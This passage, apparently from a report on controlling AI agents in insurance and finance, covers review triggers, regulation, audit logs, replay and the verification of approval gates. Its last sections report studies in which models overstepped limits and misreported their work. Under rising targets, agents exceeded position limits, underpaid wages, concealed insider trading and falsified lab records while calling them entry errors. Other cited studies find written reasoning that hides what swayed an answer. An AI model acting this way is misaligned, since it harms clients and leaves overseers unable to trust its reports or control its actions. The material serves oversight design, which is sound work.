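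Choosing the cases more carefully helps more. A review is worth its cost if

p × L × q > c

where p is the probability that the agent is wrong, L the loss that can't be reversed afterwards, q the probability that the reviewer notices the error, and c the cost of the review. Ten minutes at €60 an hour cost €10. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers notice half of its errors, a review pays for itself when L is above €1,000. For a €300 claim the expected benefit is €3, while for €20,000 to a new account it is €200. The loss has to include harm to the customer. Otherwise the formula would never send a wrongly refused claim to a person, because refusing it saves the insurer money.

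The firm should base its triggers for human review on risk, not on how many reviewers it has. If the triggers produce more cases than the reviewers can handle, the firm has to slow the agent down or narrow its task. A request that nobody has answered by the deadline must not count as approved. For an urgent claim, the insurer can set a safer fallback in advance, such as an interim payment for a hotel after a house fire.

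Triggers also leave most decisions without review. Suppose the agent is wrong in 4% of the 1,800 escalated cases and 1% of the other 8,200, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. They let through 22 of 72 errors, while another 82 never reach them. Nearly four fifths of the errors that take effect therefore come from decisions that no one reviewed. Better reviewers wouldn't catch those errors, so the firm needs to check a random sample of the unescalated decisions to find out whether the 1% estimate is right, and it needs better triggers if it isn't.

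### An underwriting system without the power to bind

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, need no triggers for human approval because they leave every decision to an underwriter. Their agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a company's application and the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation. A second copy of the model, acting as a sceptical internal reviewer, compares every stated fact with the documents and lists discrepancies. The agent revises its draft once, and the underwriter then accepts, changes or overrides the recommendation. The agent's tools can only read data, and its output form has no field for a binding action.

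The test used 500 curated cases from a dataset of underwriting conversations: 100 simple, 250 medium and 150 complex. Experienced underwriters chose the right decision for each case, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Smaller tests contained contradictory documents, unfamiliar types of business and attempts to manipulate the agent.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
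| Recommendations that match the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| The same, complex cases only | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases wrongly recommended for acceptance | 18 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Contradictory submissions noticed | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unfamiliar business referred to a person | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. Without the critic, the agent recommended the standard price. The critic noticed the menu, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on clarifying the alcohol sales. In another case, neither the agent nor the critic fully recognised that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special rule. Since both roles use the same model, they are likely to miss some of the same problems.

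The critic looks like good value because it halves the number of wrong recommendations and adds about $0.26 per case in model calls. On unfamiliar business, the agent alone referred only a fifth of cases, which is a warning about relying on novelty triggers. But 20 cases is a small sample, and a firm that relies on an agent to report its own uncertainty should test that on its own business.

The experiment does not show how well underwriters catch the remaining errors. Roy and Singh list the underwriters' override rate among their measures but report no figure for it. The 96% is therefore the accuracy the insurer would get if its underwriters accepted every recommendation. Manual underwriting scores 100% by definition, because accuracy is measured against the experts' decisions, although the paper elsewhere gives a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases. Roy and Singh describe their results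 as upper bounds on performance in production, since real submissions are messier.

In 25 cases designed to test whether the agent stays within its authority, the agent alone suggested actions beyond it seven times, and the agent with the critic never did. With only 25 cases, the true rate with the critic could still be as high as 11%. This hardly matters for binding decisions, because a suggestion can't issue a policy when the tools only read data.

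Median time per case fell from 120 minutes to around 30, of which the underwriter spent five to ten, close to the ten minutes assumed above. If a person had to review each of 10,000 decisions a day for ten minutes, the work would occupy 222 people, even without breaks or absences.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

An underwriter who reviewed these recommendations all day would see a wrong one about every four hours. A wrongly accepted risk, the more expensive error, would come up once every 17 hours. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for an object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Making the agent more accurate can therefore lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors.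 The total number of errors left after review usually still falls, but by less than the agent's accuracy suggests.

A confident recommendation also influences experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Wrong suggestions were much more common in this study than they would be in a good product, so the experiment measures how readily experts follow bad advice, not how often they receive it.

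*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people on their own outperformed the AI. This is an argument for insurers to send people the questions they know more about than the agent does, such as whether a widow's late report deserves leniency, and not to waste their time on recalculating a solvency ratio.

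None of these experiments took place in insurance or banking, and none involved an agent asking for permission to act. The mammography study is the closest match, because professionals checked a machine's suggestion in their own field. In finance, the best-documented case is the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings with a single click, but one incident doesn't show how often this happens.

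An insurer can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by putting cases with known errors into the queue, marked so that the gate will never execute them. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. The firm can then use this estimate for q in the formula above. For a few high-stakes cases, reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the agent's. This takes longer but prevents the agent's recommendation from influencing them.

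Another response to human reviewers' limited attention is to have AI check AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's June draft favours this approach, with recommendations shaped by the limits of human review at scale. Roy and Singh's critic supports using AI as a first filter. Using it as the only check on a binding decision would be risky, since every judge model in Shang and colleagues' test missed some violations.

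### What supervisors ask for

The FSB published its final practices for AI on 15 October 2026 and strengthened the parts on agents after comments on the June draft. The news outlet CNA reported that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how material and risky the use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The practices leave the thresholds to the firm, which seems right because a treaty that is trivial for one reinsurer can be decisive for another.

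The FSB also dropped a line that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final text warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The old comparison would have encouraged firms to give an agent the same kind of authority as a junior underwriter. An employee normally understands that splitting a contract to stay under a limit defeats the limit's purpose, but an agent may simply treat each smaller contract as permissible. Firms therefore have to spell out in an agent's limits what they can leave unsaid with staff.

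The practices in the FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), are advisory. Its opening page states that the board's activities create no legal rights or obligations. The FSB (2026) presented the draft as a menu of 12 practices that firms could apply, and Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend to set an international standard. A national supervisor can still ask a bank why it ignored the practices.

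In Britain, the FCA issued two sets of guidance within five weeks. The first, published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice and includes 20 short case studies. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the regulator expects escalation triggers, human oversight and personally accountable senior managers, and thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) quotes the FCA as calling its good-practice examples "illustrative" and "non-exhaustive". They apply equally to vendor tools and AI embedded in other software.

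The second, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes its central demand, that firms show they understand their systems' autonomy, the risks, and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations". Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their area and make sure escalation arrangements are adequate. A firm with 40 reviewers should therefore know what will happen if claims rise from 10,000 to 50,000 the day after a hurricane.

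The November guidance also covers agents that act for customers. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on the day the guidance appeared, and Meta says Muse can renew car insurance. An insurer's agent could soon agree a renewal with a customer's agent without any person reading it. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it is allowed to do and which consents exist, and to consider whether they should accept payments on its instructions. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) also reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Approval from a customer's software is weaker evidence of consent than approval from the customer, so the insurer's gate should record which it received.

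EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management, addressed to national supervisors, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It calls for human oversight in proportion to the risk and holds insurers responsible for the systems they use, including those from vendors. The opinion creates no new duties, but the laws it interprets are binding.

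American states regulate insurance themselves and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under its model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states had adopted by 2025, every insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems. The controls should reflect the possible harm to consumers and how far people take part in the final decision. The bulletin doesn't require human involvement in every decision. Insurers have sold car and home policies online for years with no underwriter involved, so Roy and Singh overstate the rules when they write that regulations mandate an underwriter's approval for all coverage decisions. Colorado has gone further than the bulletin with a binding regulation on how insurers govern algorithms and outside consumer data, first for life insurance and since 2025 also for car and health insurance.

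| Supervisor | Advice | Binding law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | Final practices, October 2026 | None of its own |
| FCA | Good and poor practice, October 2026, and agentic AI guidance, November 2026 | Consumer Duty, senior managers' duties |
| EIOPA | Opinion, August 2025 | Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive |
| US state regulators | NAIC model bulletin, December 2023 | State laws on unfair practices, and special rules such as Colorado's |

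None of these texts limits how many cases one reviewer may handle or specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch, so a firm can meet the wording of all of them with an approval step that stops almost nothing.

### Who answers for a breach

If a vendor's agent accepts a treaty that breaks the reinsurer's limits, the reinsurer answers to its supervisor. Article 49 of Solvency II keeps insurers fully responsible for their obligations when they outsource an activity. The FCA also holds the firm and its senior managers responsible, whether they built the system or bought it. Legal 500 reports that, under guidance from Britain's competition authority, businesses remain responsible under consumer law for what an agent does, even if they use an outside supplier.

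Under British law, the FCA can also act against an individual senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Its sanctions include fines, public censure and a ban from regulated work.

In a case from before AI agents, a supplier's failure did not protect a bank executive from a fine. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed the supplier properly. The bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

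Many firms may be exposed in the same way. In the British survey of October 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for those systems. These are useful, but a vendor's certificate does little to show that the firm itself understands how the agent behaves.

A contract can shift some of the loss to the vendor. If it caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of €200,000, and the agent wrongly accepts a treaty that costs the reinsurer €20 million, the vendor pays at most 1% of the loss. The more valuable clauses let the reinsurer use its own powers by giving it advance notice of a new model version, access to the agent's records, and the ability to stop the agent without calling the vendor first.

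A vendor can also have its own regulatory duties. The FCA warned in November that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it if its product gives financial advice or provides payment services. A company that sells software to a licensed insurer will often fall outside these rules, while one whose agent arranges insurance directly for consumers may need authorisation.

A reviewer who handles 45 cases a day and misses one error a week has probably done as well as the job allows. The manager who set that workload, chose the triggers and never measured how many errors reviewers miss will find it much harder to show that they took reasonable steps. People inside the firm may still be tempted to blame whoever clicked "approve". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system over which they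 had little control.

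## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Suppose an auditor asks a year later why the reinsurer accepted the windstorm treaty on that day and whether it was within limits. By then the portfolio has changed, the vendor has replaced the language model, and the underwriters involved may have left. The firm can answer only from what its systems stored at the time. Some firms would struggle to answer. According to National Law Review, the FCA observed in October 2026 that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

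### A sample entry

The table shows a record that would answer the auditor, using the figures from the first section and some invented details.

| Part of the record | Entry for the windstorm treaty |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Accept €20 million of cover for a premium of €1.6 million; the agent's full output, the draft wording, and each extracted term with its clause number |
| Data snapshot | Own funds of €600 million, SCR of €400 million and the portfolio at 14:00 on 9 June 2026, including approved contracts not yet booked |
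| Versions | Language model and settings, prompt, tools, catastrophe model, capital model, and rule set 41, in force since 1 April |
| Capital effect | SCR rises by €12 million to €412 million; solvency ratio falls from 150% to 145.6% |
| Result of the check | Pass: 145.2% after a 0.3% allowance for model error, against a floor of 145%; no match on the sanctions list |
| Approvals and overrides | Underwriting committee approved this treaty at this size at 15:10; no waivers |
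| Execution | Gate repeated the check and sent the acceptance at 15:12; broker's system confirmed receipt |

The snapshot has to preserve the figures as they stood at the decision, even if someone corrects them later. If the accounts department finds in August that own funds in June were €590 million, the correct ratio after the treaty was 143.2%. The treaty met the limit on the figures the firm had in June but breached it on the corrected ones. An auditor needs both results, the first to assess the agent and its gate and the second to assess the accounts.

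Refused proposals need the same record as accepted ones. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends giving every attempt its own identifier, because a later success can otherwise hide an earlier failure. If the agent first proposed the treaty at €30 million, was refused, and then proposed €20 million, the file should include both proposals and the refusal.

### What a hash chain proves

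An append-only log accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. Whoever administers the storage can usually get around this, so a firm can add a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the recorded ratio from 144.6% to 145.6%, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the entry no longer matches its hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could also recalculate every later hash, or delete the most recent entries. The firm should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its external auditor, perhaps once an hour. The auditor can then detect any change to entries made before the last delivery, but entries added since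 then can still be altered without detection.

An entry can be false even with these protections. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the requests to Anthropic's models left out the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, but the log recorded a temperature of zero. A hash chain would have protected that false value. The software also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs, putting empty lists where the tools' results belonged. If a program hashes an entry only after such a rewrite, the chain will verify even though the evidence is gone.

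A chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. Gaps in the numbering reveal deleted entries, but they don't reveal a treaty that the agent accepted through an unguarded email account, because it was never logged. To find it, someone has to compare the log with outside records, such as broker and bank statements, and look for commitments that have no entry. The gate can help by writing its entry before it releases an action and blocking the action if the log is unavailable.

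### Replaying the check

Replay means running a recorded decision again from its stored inputs. Replaying the deterministic check should give an identical result. To allow this, Chen designed the gate described earlier so that each recorded event depends only on the proposal, the state of the systems and the contract. If a capital model relies on simulation, the seed of its random number generator must also be stored. Without the seed, two runs give slightly different SCRs, which could change the result for the treaty because it cleared its floor by only 0.2 percentage points.

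If the replay gives a different result, either the record is missing an input or someone has changed the software without changing its version number. If the result matches, the auditor knows that the gate applied the recorded rule to the recorded facts, but the facts may still be wrong.

Replay also lets the auditor change one fact at a time. If the agent overlooked a reinstatement clause, for example, the auditor can rerun the check with €40 million instead of €20 million. The treaty then adds about €24 million to the SCR, the ratio is 141.5%, and the check rejects the treaty. This shows that the agent misread the treaty but the arithmetic was correct, so the firm knows what to repair and which other treaties to look at.

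### Replaying the language model

Rerunning a language model on the same input may not reproduce its original answer. The model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution. At a temperature of zero it picks the most likely word instead, but tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what other requests the server is handling, may change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer can then differ too. If the vendor has retired the model, it can't be rerun at all.

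Khatchadourian measured how consistently agents behave when they handle the same case repeatedly, using two invented financial workflows with 50 cases each. In the first, the agent investigated a transaction alert and chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. In the second, it dealt with faulty data, such as a negative trade price. Local models handled each case eight times and vendor-hosted models three times, for a total of 2,957 runs, including a baseline without tools. The table shows the percentage of cases in which every run agreed.

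| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: same decision | Alerts: same sequence of tools | Faulty data: same decision | Faulty data: same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (local) | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
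| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Gemini Pro covered 44 alerts and Opus 25 data problems. The number of runs affects comparisons between rows, because an agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer 10% of the time will be unanimous in 73% of cases over three runs but only about 43% over eight. The table therefore understates how well the local models did. The Claude models also ran at the vendor's default temperature, while the others ran at zero.

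With the negative price, Sonnet decided to quarantine the data in all three runs, but it called the tool that alerts a person in only one. Comparing only the decisions would show perfect agreement and miss this difference.

Some of the decisions may not have come from the models, because the software filled in a default when it couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, and it didn't record that it had done so. High agreement can also be worthless. The baseline, an IBM Granite model, reached the same decision every time in all 50 alerts without looking up any customers.

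In an earlier study of financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco ran models 16 times per condition at a temperature of zero. Two small models always produced the same output, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. The larger models in these studies tend to be less repeatable, but there are too few models to call this a rule, and newer ones may behave differently.

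*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models outside finance on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, with each task run ten times at a temperature of one. On a consistency scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the values passed to the tools scored 0.69. The final texts matched exactly in under 5% of comparisons. Differences in the values were not significantly related to success, presumably because many were search terms or date formats. This gives a reinsurer little reassurance, because the values its agent passes on include the amount of cover.

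A firm can get much better repeatability by running the model itself. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of trading agents, used a temperature of zero and software that keeps a reply independent of the other requests on the server. Identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. If a decision takes ten calls and mismatches are independent, about 98% of decisions would repeat in full. A firm that rents a model through a vendor's service usually can't control the server this way.

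The record has to contain the model's exact output and what each tool returned, because a prompt and a model name are not enough to regenerate that output. Rerunning the model is still useful because it shows how firm the original proposal was. If the agent accepts the same treaty in only six runs out of ten, the underwriter would probably want to know before approving it.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

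Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out a factor that changed the answer, so an auditor can't rely on it alone to explain the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is honest.

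These were easy hints, which a model can use without writing anything down. The research organisation METR tested harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the model needed several steps to use a hint, those steps nearly always appeared in its reasoning. Both results can be right. A long calculation about layers and reinstatements will probably leave traces in the text, while a broker's remark that a competitor has already signed can sway the model without being mentioned. Both studies used models from 2025, and neither involved financial decisions.

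Vendors also often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and that summary can contain errors, as o3's did in the cash-management test.

Experiments are better evidence of what caused a decision than the model's own account. To find out whether the broker's remark mattered, the firm can run the stored case 20 times with the remark and 20 times without it. If the agent proposes acceptance 18 times with the remark and 7 times without, the remark almost certainly had an effect, whatever reasons the agent gave. The firm needs repeated runs because a single changed answer could be chance, and it needs access to the same model version.

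The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal an error such as a misread clause, but the firm should label it as the model's output. For the official reason, the firm can rely on the result of the check and a short note from the people who approved the treaty.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk when they concern natural persons: assessing creditworthiness or setting credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

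| Decision | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Whether a consumer is creditworthy | Yes |
| Price of a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Credit for a company | No |
| Price of car or home insurance | No |
| Payment of an insurance claim | No |
| Detection of financial fraud | No, the credit entry excludes it |
| Reinsurance treaty, share order or payment between banks | No |

These duties therefore don't cover the windstorm treaty, however large it is. A sole trader is a natural person, so a loan to one is probably covered. A system on the list can avoid the classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, but never if it profiles people, as credit scoring nearly always does.

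Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the firm that uses it) monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

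These duties are less specific than the sample entry. Article 12 doesn't mention the firm's capital position, and a lender could meet the six-month minimum but have deleted its logs by the time of an audit a year later. Financial law often sets longer periods. The EU's markets regulation, MiFIR, requires investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years, whether or not AI was involved.

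The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before their date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that plans to replace its credit model in 2028 should therefore build logging into the new one from the start.

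### Personal data in the log

A full record of a decision about a reinsurance treaty between two companies contains little personal data. For a health insurance quote, the record may include the applicant's medical history, the agent's searches, and model reasoning that suggests the applicant may be depressed. That suggestion is new sensitive information that nobody gave the insurer, and it may be wrong.

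The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask a firm to erase their data, although the firm may refuse where it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. An insurer can't keep all personal data indefinitely just because an auditor might ask for it.

A hash chain makes deletion awkward, because removing an entry breaks every link after it. One solution is to keep personal data outside the chain, encrypt each customer's file with its own key, and put only the hash of the encrypted file into the log. When the retention period ends, the firm destroys the key and all its copies. The chain still verifies, but nobody can read the file. Hashing the unencrypted data would be weaker, because a computer can hash all ten million possible seven-digit policy numbers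 in seconds and find the match.

After the key is gone, the firm can no longer replay decisions that depended on the medical data. It can keep the rule version and the result, but an auditor then has to take the inputs on trust. The retention period should therefore run for at least as long as customers can complain or sue.

Data protection law can also require a good record. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An insurer that copies this explanation from the model's written reasoning may give the customer a false one.

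### Incidents and near misses

Firms must send some records to the regulator quickly. In Britain, new FCA rules on incident reports apply from 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) defines an operational incident as one or more linked events that disrupt the firm's operations and, as a result, either disrupt a service to someone outside the firm or affect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data. The firm must report the incident if it reasonably believes it poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, to the soundness of the firm or other market participants, or to market stability and confidence.

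Firms must report an incident within 24 hours of deciding that it meets a threshold, and the FCA expects them to report sooner if they can. Payment service providers must report within four hours of first detecting the incident. Banks and Solvency II insurers are among the firms that must update their reports as the incident develops.

Wrongly stopping payment on thousands of flood claims would probably meet this definition. Wrongly accepting a treaty might not, even if it threatened the reinsurer's solvency, because the broker would have received the service it asked for. The firm would still have to consider its general duty under the FCA's Principle 11 to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told about.

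In March, the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), which sets out the final rules, stated that "firms do not have to report near-misses". In October, the regulator took a different line on AI in a speech by its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu. Legal 500 reports that the rules "will extend" to near misses, which sounds like a coming change, while The Paypers reports that firms' incident reporting must extend to them, which sounds like an existing expectation. Under the March text, firms still report near misses to the FCA only through the general duties and their usual supervisory contact.

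Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, reported in October that the UK government was also considering near-miss reporting for AI in connection with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A critic in the article objected that the government was only considering the idea.

Firms also need their own definition of a near miss, because most refusals by a gate are routine. If an agent makes 10,000 proposals a day and the gate refuses 1% of them, reporting every refusal would produce 100 reports a day, which nobody would read. The firm could instead judge each refusal by what would have happened without the last control that worked. Refusing a treaty slightly too large for the remaining headroom is routine, but it is a near miss when the gate stops a proposal for €200 million of cover that should have been €20 million and that the committee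 had already approved. The firm can tell the two apart only if its record of the refusal includes the approval and the calculated capital effect.

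## Testing whether the constraints hold

If a vendor assures the reinsurer that its agent stays within its limits, the vendor is making four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What a proof can settle | What needs testing | What needs monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the law or the board's decision | Only whether the rules contradict each other | Past decisions and lawyers' test cases | Changes in the law and in the limits |
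| The check computes the formula correctly | The logic and the ledger, for every input | The capital estimate and the production code | Estimated SCRs against later full calculations |
| Every binding action passes through the check | Whether anything but the gate has access, for one set of permissions | Attempts to go around the gate | Commitments in outside records that are missing from the log |
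| The agent behaves acceptably where no check applies | Nothing at present | Simulated and past cases | Live behaviour |

### What a proof of the gate covers

Testing checks a gate on some inputs, while formal verification proves a statement about all of them. For a ledger with budget B, the useful statement to prove is that the reserved total R never exceeds B. R starts at zero, and the gate adds a reserve c only if R + c ≤ B. Each step therefore keeps R within the budget, and by induction R never exceeds B. This proof does not depend on the language model's behavior. Chen makes that a design rule, under which no theorem about the gate may depend on the model obeying its prompt.

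The argument assumes that the gate compares and adds in a single step. Suppose a programmer overlooks this, and each request reads the total, compares it with the budget and then writes the new total. Two requests with three steps each can interleave in 20 orders. In 18 of them, both requests read the old total before either writes, so both can pass, like the two treaties that agents checked against the same morning's figures. A tester who submits one request after the other sees only the two orders that work. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible order of events, finds the fault. Once the programmer fixes it, the model checker can confirm that no order lets both requests through.

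Other properties of Chen's gate can also be proved. Its classification rules put every action into exactly one of the seven classes, and each safe default is its own safe default, so a downgrade can't continue forever. But the rules rely on developers' descriptions of each tool. If a developer has wrongly recorded that the email tool can't bind outside parties, the gate will misclassify an acceptance sent by email, even though the theorem still holds.

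A proof also usually concerns a mathematical model of the program, and the production code may differ from that model. For Cedar, the policy language described earlier, Amazon's developers wrote a model in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always outweighs one permitting it. They then ran the model and the production code on millions of random requests and looked for differences. This testing is very thorough, but it doesn't prove that the code matches the model.

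No proof covers the accuracy of the capital estimate, which the firm still has to test against the full model.

To check the third claim, a program can read the access lists and prove that only the gate's account can release payments. The proof no longer holds if someone gives the agent a temporary password during an outage. A firm can also run a daily test that tries to send one cent past the gate with the agent's credentials and raises an alarm if the payment goes through.

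### Where the agent acts without a check

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on every input, so the fourth claim is based on estimates. The gate can't check the wording of an email or detect a restaurant entered as a shop. Testers can systematically vary the few fields in a payment, but they can't cover the practically unlimited number of possible emails.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that handles each step correctly 99.9% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error only about 95% of the time, if errors are independent. The firm's situation also changes. An agent tested while the insurer had headroom of 40 has never had to choose between taking a profitable treaty and staying within a limit only 4.7 away. Tests of one agent at a time can't show what happens when several agents draw on the same headroom.

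### Agents with a target to meet

In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure. GPT-4 concealed insider trading to avoid negative consequences, as *The Secret Agenda* (2025) recounts. Newer experiments use many more scenarios and current models.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in portfolio management, market making, financial advice and credit, wage setting and online pricing. Software checked most decisions against a threshold, and another language model judged the ones that depended on wording. The share of the actions the agents took that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

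The results for a portfolio's position limit are the most useful for designing tests. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when the user openly asked them to. But when the agent only had a return target to meet, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of cases, and two more did so in over 30%. All eight would have scored perfectly on a test that consisted only of requests for forbidden actions.

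Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, gave them a memory of earlier periods, and raised the target every ten. The table compares the violation rates for portfolio management with those from the single-decision tests, which also included misleading reports.

| Model | Single decisions | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
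| GLM-5 | 0.3% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.6% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.3% | 0% | 90% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 0% | 100% | 96.7% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

From period 11, no permitted trade could reach the target. In control runs where the target stayed the same, no model broke the limit, so the higher target caused the violations. The two models with the best scores on single decisions were among the worst under a rising target. Models that followed one rule also didn't necessarily follow another. In a similar experiment, GPT-5.4 never paid less than the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan, but five other models did once their cost target fell to 2,200 yuan.

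These rates don't estimate how often a real portfolio agent would break its limits, because the researchers deliberately set impossible targets. They do suggest a simple precaution, which is for a firm to calculate whether any permitted strategy would reach a target before giving it to an agent.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), whose results include models from 2026, also includes impossible targets. Agents worked in simulated computer systems on 40 tasks, four of them in finance, and a performance figure measured their success. In one task, a clinical trial needed 50 patients a day, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others and described them as data entry errors. An underwriting agent that could edit the records the gate reads could likewise falsify a sum insured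 to pass the treaty check.

Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of runs, and nine had rates of 25% or more. Rates also varied widely by setting. When agents checked experimental data for a journal submission, 66.7% of runs contained a violation, compared with 4.5% for a grant renewal that involved nearly the same work. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent tested on claims will behave the same way in underwriting. Four language models judged the runs without human verification, though at least three of them agreed on 96.5% of the runs.

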